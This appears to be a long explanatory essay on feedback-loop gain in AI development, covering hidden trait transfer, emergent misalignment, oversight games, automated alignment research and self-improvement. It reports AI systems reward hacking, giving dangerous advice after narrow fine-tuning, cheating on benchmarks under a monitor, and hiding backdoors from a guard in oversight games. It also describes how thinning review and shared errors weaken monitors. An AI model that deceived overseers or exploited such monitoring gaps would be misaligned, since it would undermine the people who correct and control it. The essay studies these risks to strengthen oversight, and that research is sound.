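In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues followed a hidden trait through ten generations of models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls, had it generate number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. They then trained another fresh copy on that model's numbers, and so on. They repeated the chain three times. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 prompts about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

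The first drop is the largest, but it is also the only step in which the training data changed from owl text to numbers. After that, the average gain per round was 0.86 up to the fifth generation and 0.93 from the fifth to the tenth. The gain would rise like this if the trait had several parts and some copied better than others, since the parts that copied badly would disappear first.

Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activations had moved in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. By this measure, the gain rose from 0.955 to 0.985, and the tenth generation kept 57.5% of the teacher's shift. A power law with an exponent of 0.11 fits the decline closely. As an illustration, if that fit continued to hold, the shift would take more than 500 generations to fall to half its first-generation value.

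The two measures can disagree. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, yet their activations were still shifted on every prompt. Adding one of those students' shifts to the base model's activations made the base model mention owls in about 19% of answers, also without the system prompt. A developer who measured only behaviour without that prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

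These gains come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because the filter kept most of their teachers' output. Among eight teachers trained identically apart from the random seed, the share of output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate chain, whose teacher mostly answered in words, few examples passed the filter and the trait disappeared. Each generation also restarted from the base model, which adds further damping.

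Traits visible in the data mostly behave the same way. In experiments that trained on the model's chat answers or documents and restarted every round, Roe and colleagues found that most traits held steady or faded. One persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Only 12 of 270 document-training trials showed growth, and small changes could reverse it. In one chat experiment, a superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples but collapsed when it trained on 26. None of ten repeat runs with new random seeds reproduced that growth, and the responses in the original run degenerated into strings of lucky emojis.

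Not every trait fades. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tracked the gap in how models treated men and women when predicting occupations from short biographies. The gap generally widened over rounds of training on synthetic text, and did so before scores on a general knowledge test fell significantly. It stayed roughly level in models trained on human text. For this trait, G may exceed one, at least for a few rounds.

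### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a different way for a disposition to enter the loop, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), it praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

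Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, using 5,400 training examples in each of four fields. Before this training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions less than 0.1% of the time. The rate rose to 4% after training on insecure code, and to between 20% and 26% after training on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They cite an explanation that changing the model's character in general takes a smaller adjustment to its parameters than teaching it to misbehave in only one field.

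Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking had spread to other behaviour in a similar way. Kaczér and colleagues note that even harmless reward hacks in fine-tuning data can cause emergent misalignment. In loops where a program or a learned judge supplies the reward, a flaw in the check could therefore change more than the skill developers are training.

These experiments end with the first affected model, so they measure how a disturbance starts but not how much of it survives a round. Roe and colleagues come closest to measuring this, because misalignment was one of the traits they planted and tracked. In one set-up with a 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment grew when each round used 30 documents but held steady or faded when each round used 50 or more. No one has yet measured G for misalignment that began as a side effect of reward hacking.

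A developer might damp a trait by bringing in a teacher from outside the chain of models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a student's pattern of misalignment followed its teacher more closely than the source of the data. An aligned teacher could even realign a misaligned student using data matching the material that had misaligned it.

### Text about misbehaving AI

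Models are also trained on what people write about AI, including science fiction and research on how AI systems might deceive their makers. If this text makes models misbehave, and their misbehaviour prompts people to write more of it, published writing becomes part of the feedback loop.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the first half of this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models answered thousands of questions by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action on 45% of the main set of questions. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, about 1% of the training data, raised it to 51%, while adding a similar amount of text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

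The harmful effect did not extend to questions on subjects the added documents had not covered. On those questions, the baseline model and the model trained on text about misbehaving AI both chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the model trained on positive text. The benefit of positive text persisted after further training for helpfulness and safety, although the model trained on text about misbehaving AI then also scored better than the baseline. The added documents resembled the test questions, which probably made both effects larger.

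Tice and colleagues trained one generation of models in these experiments, using documents from other models. They did not measure how much new text about misbehaving AI a misbehaving model would cause people to write. That amount could be tiny, and without it the gain of the whole loop is unknown. Of the ways to damp the loop that their results suggest, adding text about AI behaving well has the smallest drawback. It lowered scores on seven ability tests by at most four percentage points on average.

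### Stability when predictions change the data

The theory of performative prediction covers loops in which a model's predictions alter the data on which developers retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, showed that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The condition, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states it, is

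ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. The least curvature of the training loss is γ, and β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or the parameters. Dividing both sides of ε < γ/β by γ/β gives εβ/γ < 1, and the left side bounds the loop gain.

If two deployed versions of a model differ by d, their data differ by at most εd, so the slope of the loss differs by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the parameters that minimize it differ by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the difference by at most εβ/γ.

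Suppose a retailer would sell 100 units of a product with no forecast, but stocks and advertises according to a model's forecast θ. Average sales are then 100 + εθ, and the model learns the average by minimizing half the squared error, so γ = β = 1. Each retraining gives

θ(t+1) = 100 + ε·θ(t)

and G = ε. At a sensitivity of 1.1, the forecasts after a start at zero are 100, 210, 331 and 464, and they grow without limit.

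A ridge penalty adds (λ/2)·θ² to the loss, which penalizes large parameters. It raises the curvature from 1 to 1 + λ, so the forecast and the gain become

θ(t+1) = (100 + ε·θ(t)) / (1 + λ), with G = ε/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.2 the gain is 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92, and the loop is stable. The forecast nevertheless settles at 100/(1 + 0.2 − 1.1), which is 1,000 units, or ten times the sales that would have occurred without any forecast. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

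| Ridge penalty λ | Loop gain G | Forecast settles at | Sales at that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | Grows by about 91 a round | Grows by 100 a round |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 250 | 375 |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 100 | 210 |

The forecast is wrong in every stable row because the penalty pulls it below the resulting sales. At λ = 1.1, the forecast matches the undisturbed value of 100, but actual sales are 210. Without a penalty, the only forecast that would equal the resulting sales is minus 1,000 units, which is meaningless as a sales figure, and retraining moves the forecast away from that value.

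A loop can converge reliably to the worst available model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs an example where the stable point has the highest possible average loss on the data that the model itself brings about. In that example, this happens whenever the gain bound εβ/γ exceeds 0.5, and the loop still converges reliably as long as the bound is below 1.

The theorem as it stands does not apply to neural networks, because their loss has no minimum curvature in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues showed that without such curvature, retraining may fail to converge at any positive sensitivity. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by requiring the loss to have minimum curvature in the model's predictions instead. Its gain bound grows with the square root of the sensitivity, so halving the sensitivity lowers the bound by only about 30%.

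### Repeated self-distillation

A ridge penalty can also remove what the model has learned. In self-distillation, a model trains on the predictions of an earlier model of the same design. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses this for curve fitting with a penalty on complexity. Each round further limits the set of basis functions, the simple curves that add up to the solution. A few rounds can reduce overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its data, but more rounds lead to underfitting, where it misses real structure.

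With a fixed ridge penalty c, each round of training keeps a fraction s/(s + c) of each basis function, where s measures how strongly the data and the model support it. This fraction is the basis function's loop gain, and it is always below one. For example, if c = 0.01 and three basis functions have strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, one round keeps 99%, 91% and 50% of them, and ten rounds keep about 91%, 39% and 0.1%.

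If the weakest component is noise, the first few rounds improve the model. But no new data replace what the later rounds remove, so the useful components eventually fade too. Regularization removes whatever incurs a large penalty, whether it is error or knowledge.

### When regularization strengthens a trait

Regularization could leave a trait that is simple to represent almost unchanged, or even strengthen it. Feng and colleagues tested this directly on subliminal learning. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions of change it can contain, so a low rank regularizes strongly.

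Student models were trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student whose parameters could all change named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student limited to a rank-1 update did so 87% of the time. A high-rank student barely acquired the trait without a penalty on the size of its update, but acquired it strongly with one. In a related experiment based on direct preference optimization, raising the KL penalty's weight β from 0.04 to 0.16 also strengthened the hidden trait.

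Feng and colleagues suspect that acquiring a general preference for cats is a simpler change than memorizing thousands of arbitrary numbers. Regularization makes memorizing harder, so the student fits the data by adopting the preference. More varied data had the same effect, and with 500,000 sequences even unrestricted fine-tuning transferred the trait strongly.

This contradicts Nief and colleagues, who found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning, and concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. They had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for all ranks. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak with a single learning rate, but it disappeared when they tuned the rate separately for each rank. Their main results use the learning rate that made the trait strongest, so the transfer rates they report are closer to a worst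 case than to a typical one. They studied mostly simple preferences and expect that more complicated traits may need higher ranks.

Vo et al. and König et al. measured gains in students trained at rank 16, a fairly regularized setting. G could be quite different in other settings, even for the same trait and data.

### Defences against emergent misalignment

The results are more encouraging when the misalignment is visible in the training data. Kaczér and colleagues compared five defences that a company could apply while fine-tuning a model on a customer's data. The ideal defence would stop the misbehaviour from spreading and still let the model learn the customer's task, however odd, so they counted the narrow harmful behaviour in the training data as something the model should learn. The table gives results from single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four fields.

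| Defence | Cut in broad misalignment | Narrow behaviour learned, relative to no defence | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards the original model | 92% | 49% | Could not learn arithmetic with redefined symbols |
| Penalty on changes in internal activations | 2% | 101% | Little effect on ordinary tasks |
| Steering towards an "evil" direction during training | 97% | 53% | Maths score 66% or lower after reinforcement learning, against 91% without it |
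| Instruction to be evil during training | 42% | 93% | Little effect on ordinary tasks |
| Mixing in 5% selected safe examples | 94% | 102% | More incoherent answers than with the KL penalty or steering |

The third and fourth defences, counterintuitively, supply the bad trait from outside so that training is less likely to build it into the parameters. The mixed-in examples work best overall. The researchers chose examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals, which had made answers less coherent.

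The KL penalty had mixed effects on ordinary learning. With the penalty, the model learned none of the three harder levels of the redefined arithmetic, on which it scored 30% to 38% without it. But the model did slightly better with the penalty on questions in Faroese, a language it hardly knew. Penalizing all change seems to impair learning most when the task contradicts what the model already does.

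In the recursion d(t+1) = G·d(t) + e, these experiments measure e, because the harmful examples came from outside the loop. They do not show how the defences affect G once an affected model writes its successor's data. Given what Feng and colleagues found, the same penalty might lower e but raise G. Suppose a penalty cuts e from 1 to 0.1 but raises G from 0.5 to 0.96. The trait would then settle at 2.5 instead of 2. If G rose only to 0.9, the trait would settle at 1, so the penalty would help.

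Later work has made the measured reductions harder to interpret. *Conditional misalignment* examined common remedies, including later training on harmless data and instructions during training that present the bad behaviour as acceptable. The treated models behaved well on standard tests, but the broad misbehaviour returned when test questions contained cues from the original training data. A test without those cues would overstate the damping, as the tests without a system prompt did for the owls.

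*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that comparatively little is known about how to reduce the transfer of hidden traits or how doing so affects useful learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the trait is transmitted as a single direction in the model's activations, and that removing that direction when generating the training data prevents transfer. This approach requires knowing the trait in advance.

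*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) aims to work without that knowledge. A teacher's trait should have the same effect on the parameters whatever task the teacher's data cover, so the method looks for the component that parameter updates from different data sets share. If that component also contains abilities that the developer wants from the teacher, removing it could reduce useful learning, as the KL penalty did.

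## Human review as damping

A person reading a model's output can notice faults that nobody anticipated, whereas a developer has to choose a penalty or a data mixture before knowing what will go wrong. In a training loop, the reviewer removes those faults before they reach the next model's training set or the code used to build that model. This damping is stronger when people read more of the output and catch more of its errors.

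### Coverage and catch rate

Suppose that errors multiply 1.5 times a round when nobody reviews anything, and that reviewers check a share s of the output and catch 80% of the errors in it. Review then removes 0.8s of all errors, and

G = 1.5·(1 − 0.8s)

At s = 0.6 the gain is 0.78, so old errors die out. If output doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, s falls to 0.3 and the gain rises to 1.14, which doubles an error in a little over five rounds. The loop crosses unity gain when coverage falls to about 42%, so a 44% rise in output is enough. (These figures are illustrative, as are the other toy numbers in this section.)

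Reviewers can maintain coverage by reading faster, but damping depends on the product of coverage and catch rate. If they still check 60% of the doubled output but catch 40% of the errors instead of 80%, the gain is again 1.14. The formula also applies the same catch rate to all errors, but an error that no reviewer recognises keeps its gain of 1.5 at any coverage, as does an error in a model judge's blind spot.

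### The queue

Reviewers can also insist on reading everything, in which case overload appears as delay. If items arrive at random and review times vary at random, the average time from arrival to finished review is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Reviewers who can handle 100 items a day return each item in about 0.05 days when 80 arrive daily, 0.2 days when 95 arrive and a full day when 99 arrive. At 110 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by 10 items daily and never clears. A team near its limit gets little warning, because going from 80 to 95 arrivals adds 0.15 days per item, while going from 95 to 99 adds 0.8.

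If the next training run starts on schedule, errors still in the review queue go into it. The correction then comes a round late, which can make the loop oscillate. A team under pressure tends to shorten the queue by approving items quickly, which lowers the catch rate, or by skipping them, which lowers coverage.

### A company that doubled its output

The best measurements of this come from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it.

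By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Because the company also had more developers, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| Measure | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
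| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Time within which 90% of commented pull requests were finished | about 63 hours | about 73 hours, after a peak near 114 |

Human reviewers wrote about 1.7 times as many reviews with comments as before (a 21% share of 3.1 times the volume), or slightly more per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The overall queue sped up again in 2026 only because more pull requests bypassed human reviewers.

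How much damping the company lost depends on how well silent approvals catch errors. If only commented reviews catch errors, the gain in the toy formula rises from 1.03 to 1.25. If silent approvals catch them equally well, the gain rises from 0.43 to 0.68 and stays below 1. The company was not training models on this code, so these figures illustrate what its review coverage would mean in a training loop and are not measurements of one. He et al. also regard the firm, which set no limit on spending for AI tools, as an unusually favourable case for productivity.

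### What flat revert rates can show

Thinner review does not seem to have let many more faults through, since the share of pull requests that developers reverted fell slightly. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. Authors of AI-written changes opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin.

The encouraging interpretation is that human review remained effective. Reviewers may have read changes carefully and found nothing to comment on, and the AI reviewers may have caught many faults before a person looked. The models also improved during the study, so there may have been fewer faults to catch.

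But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and traces it to a particular change. Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch 60% of the faults, and developers later notice and revert half of the rest. The revert rate is 2%. If reviewers catch only 20% and developers notice and revert a quarter of the rest, the revert rate is still 2%, although twice as many faults reach the product. People who haven't read the code may well be slower to trace a fault to it.

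The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because lenient reviewers merge more. Less reassuringly, at the usage levels of April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown by an estimated 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say that their measures miss incidents and maintainability problems. The comment data show that human review became shallower relative to the volume of code, but it is still unclear whether this did harm.

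### Volume, trust and attention

Public code shows a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a record, so the true coverage is higher than recorded. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment. Contributors who did not own the code had their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

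*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports the same trend in leading open-source AI projects, where code output rose while human review comments per line fell. It also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic, where models now write most new code, expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up.

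A heavy workload seems to lower the catch rate as well as the coverage. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists workload among the strongest influences on review quality and describes overloaded reviewers who approve changes quickly to clear their queue. It also notes that reviewers with experience of a module miss significantly fewer defects in it. Hiring new reviewers may therefore not restore the old catch rate immediately.

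Trust has a separate effect that would remain even if reviewers had plenty of time. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

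In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one described how this begins: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another stopped trusting the output only after the AI had cited an article that didn't exist. These are recollections from a small group, but larger experiments have had similar results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

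Reviewers' trust in a better model can cancel much of its benefit. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 items and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 20 escape. An improved model makes only 20 errors, but reviewers have come to expect good work and catch only 20% of them, so 16 escape. The model makes 80% fewer errors, but only 20% fewer reach the next round. The catch rate in the formula for G has also fallen from 80% to 20%, so an error that does get in is damped much less.

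### AI reviewers

One reply is that damping can grow with capability too, because better models also make better reviewers. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with real bugs that developers had found and fixed. They gave review agents the change that had introduced each bug, without telling them that it contained one, and counted how often the bug appeared among an agent's top five comments. On 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects, the best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for the best agent available five months earlier.

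The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. The original review missed the second group, so an agent that finds those bugs adds damping that the human reviewers did not.

Agents' scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from one large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Large changes and bugs that depended on distant parts of the code were also harder, and some agents were misled by descriptions of the changes they were reviewing. The benchmark contains only bugs that people eventually found, and its score doesn't count false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

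An AI that can find bugs alone may not help a human reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The AI comments redirected the developers' attention, and they found more minor problems but no more severe ones. They also saved no time and gained no confidence. In an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

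Still, an AI reviewer can read all the output. In the loop where human coverage has fallen to 30% and the gain is 1.14, an AI reviewer that removes half of the errors people leave would lower the gain to 0.57. This assumes that it has a 50% chance of catching each error, so there is no kind of error that it consistently misses.

### When the overseen system is stronger

Oversight is harder when a model works against its overseer than when reviewers are looking for ordinary bugs in code. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this harder case by having pairs of language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In one game, Houdini hides a backdoor in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, two debaters argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them.

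They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two sides' ratings at that particular game. A Guard 400 points behind wins one time in 11. Each rating rises roughly in a straight line with the model's general ability, apart from a floor where the model can't play and a ceiling where it plays perfectly. Whether oversight keeps up therefore depends on the slopes of the two lines.

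Suppose the Guard and Houdini start evenly matched and both models gain 400 points of general ability. If the Guard's skill rises one point for each general point and Houdini's rises half a point, the Guard's chance of winning goes from 50% to 76%. If the rates are swapped, it falls to 24%. In three of the four games, the Guard's skill rose faster with general ability than Houdini's, so damping would grow with capability as long as the overseer improves as fast as the system it oversees. In the backdoor game, Houdini's skill rose faster, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard.

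A human reviewer doesn't gain 400 points with each generation of models, so Engels and colleagues analysed a chain in which a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if every step of oversight works. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final model, they estimated success at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social-deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory. A judge who guesses in debate is right half the time, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. The estimates fall further for larger gaps.

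These percentages are chances of defeating an opponent, so they can't simply replace the 80% catch rate in the formula. The models were also following instructions to misbehave in simplified games, and the calculation assumes that the links are independent. The condition on the slopes transfers most easily, because human reviewers can be treated as a Guard whose line is nearly flat.

### Automated alignment research

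Reviewers can also report faults to researchers, who then train those faults out of the model. The number of people available limits this work too. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes human labour as the limit on progress in alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. The team's AI agents beat human researchers at one open problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

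In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, ran it on a small open model for about half an hour and received a score on several public benchmarks. Methods that clearly damaged general ability did not count.

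The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers had each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

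In the loop, a method that closes a fraction of the gap between a model's score and a perfect score removes that fraction of the fault. In two tests on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Removing a quarter of the sycophancy each round would keep the loop gain below one only if training multiplied sycophancy by less than about 1.33 per round.

The experiment closest to a real loop used a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general capability index. After this training, the Opus model scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The capability gap was small, though, and nobody tested whether the correction would last through long training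 on other tasks.

These faults all had measurements that could guide the search. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that many important alignment tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise. Automated research on them could look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor agents detect, leaving developers confident in a model that is not aligned. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that their results may not extend to such work. They add that harder faults may appear only in tasks lasting days, which are slow to test, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Damping would then grow more slowly than the gain it has to offset.

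### Does the reviewer share the author's errors?

In the Anthropic study, the monitor that approved the agents' code before each training run was also Claude Opus 4.8. After the runs, another monitor scanned the records of all 1,601 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. This review found cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. Most were harmless-looking reruns of the same method in the hope of a lucky score. But the count leaves out any cheating that both the researcher and the monitor overlooked, and the agents were not trying hard to hide it. The hidden benchmark was the protection that did not depend on a monitor's judgement, because the operating system kept it out of the agents' reach.

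*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that this overlap is larger between models that are accurate or that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as capability rises, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

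Switching to another supplier's model provides only limited independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If all the forecasters are equally accurate, averaging three of them removes only about 15% of the error variance at a correlation of 0.77, and about 53% at 0.2. Forecasting differs from code review, and these models are no longer the newest, but the trend with capability gives no reason to expect their successors' errors to be more independent.

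AI review is likely to add the most damping against careless errors, which vary from one attempt to the next, and the least against errors that come from training the reviewer shares with the model. Human reviewers are slower and miss many errors, but their mistakes are less like the model's. A developer could get more damping from the same number of human hours by having people read the cases that AI reviewers are known to handle badly instead of a random share of the output.

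Any check becomes less useful as a check once developers use it as a training target, as happened with user ratings in the GPT-4o update. Verdicts from human or AI reviewers therefore supply less damping if they also serve as the reward.

### Speed and damping together

In the research loop, human review holds back good changes along with bad ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) suggests that review may limit the fraction of AI's potential contribution that reaches the next model, and may lengthen the time before an improvement leads to better research. In Burtsev's model, a longer delay slows an amplifying loop but doesn't stop the amplification, while a smaller fraction can keep the loop below the threshold for amplification. The fraction can still be high with people in the loop if they evaluate and integrate AI's work efficiently.

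Removing review therefore speeds up the loop and removes damping. Suppose that a round takes six months with review and errors have a gain of 0.78 per round, while a round without review takes three months and the gain is 1.5. After a year, the reviewed loop has run two rounds and an error has shrunk to 61% of its original size. The unreviewed loop has run four rounds and the error has grown to about five times its original size.

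Bodkin and colleagues propose a compromise that doesn't require people to read everything. Independent auditors would select a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI. If nobody in the team could explain it adequately, work on it and any release that depended on it would stop until somebody could. The audits are meant to keep the people who approve AI's work able to recognise errors, though they would remove few errors directly. The prospect of an audit may also make those people check more, since older experiments found that people who feel accountable for a decision verify more and defer less to automation. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that makes people's understanding of the work a condition for continuing development.

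## AI that speeds up AI research

In the research loop, a better model helps its developers build a better successor. The main damping is that research gets harder as it advances. The loop gain G exceeds one only if the extra help from a better model more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

### Elasticity and the core loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If a farm that uses 1% more fertilizer harvests 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3.

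Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less computing power ("compute") to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

Research adds to A at some rate, and A in turn affects that rate. Let s be the elasticity of the rate with respect to A itself. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they use up the easy ones. A also acts through AI capability, because better algorithms give a more capable model, and a more capable model does more useful research. The strength of this route is the product of two elasticities: p, for the effect of capability on the rate of improvement, and q, for the effect of A on capability. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute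 if

s + p·q > 1

The threshold is one because growth is proportional. Suppose that A doubles. If research then adds to A twice as fast, A keeps growing by the same percentage each year. If research adds to it more than twice as fast, the percentage itself rises. As long as s is below one, the condition is the same as

G = p·q / (1 − s) > 1

Diminishing returns damp the loop by raising the denominator, 1 − s. To sustain acceleration, the gain through capability has to exceed 0.5 when s = 0.5, and 2 when s = −1. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put s well below one, and studies of software and AI algorithms also find that past progress can't sustain acceleration alone.

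Full automation of research would not guarantee a gain above one. In this model, a laboratory with no human researchers can still slow down if p·q is less than 1 − s. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion".

### What one more point of capability is worth

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They then write G as a product of three factors:

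G = (return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress)

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One estimate is that efficiency triples each year, and staff and experimental compute have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about one. The third factor, estimated from the relation between compute and ECI scores in past models, is about 6.5, so doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points.

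The threshold follows from these two numbers, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. If one more ECI point raises research effort by 15%, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds about one more point. This matches the initial increase, so G = 1.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the coding agent Claude Code. At the time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report on the model, included a self-reported fourfold speed-up. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. With the other two factors unchanged, G is about 0.56.

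They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make 0.56 an overestimate. But the other two factors are uncertain too. Estimates of progress in all training methods, not just pretraining, range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices. Its calculation is illustrative and uses figures that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Per point | G if efficiency triples each year | G if efficiency rises tenfold each year |
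|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

One of the six combinations gives a value above 1. Other evidence points to a lower estimate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return to research for the same progress.

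### How much faster researchers work

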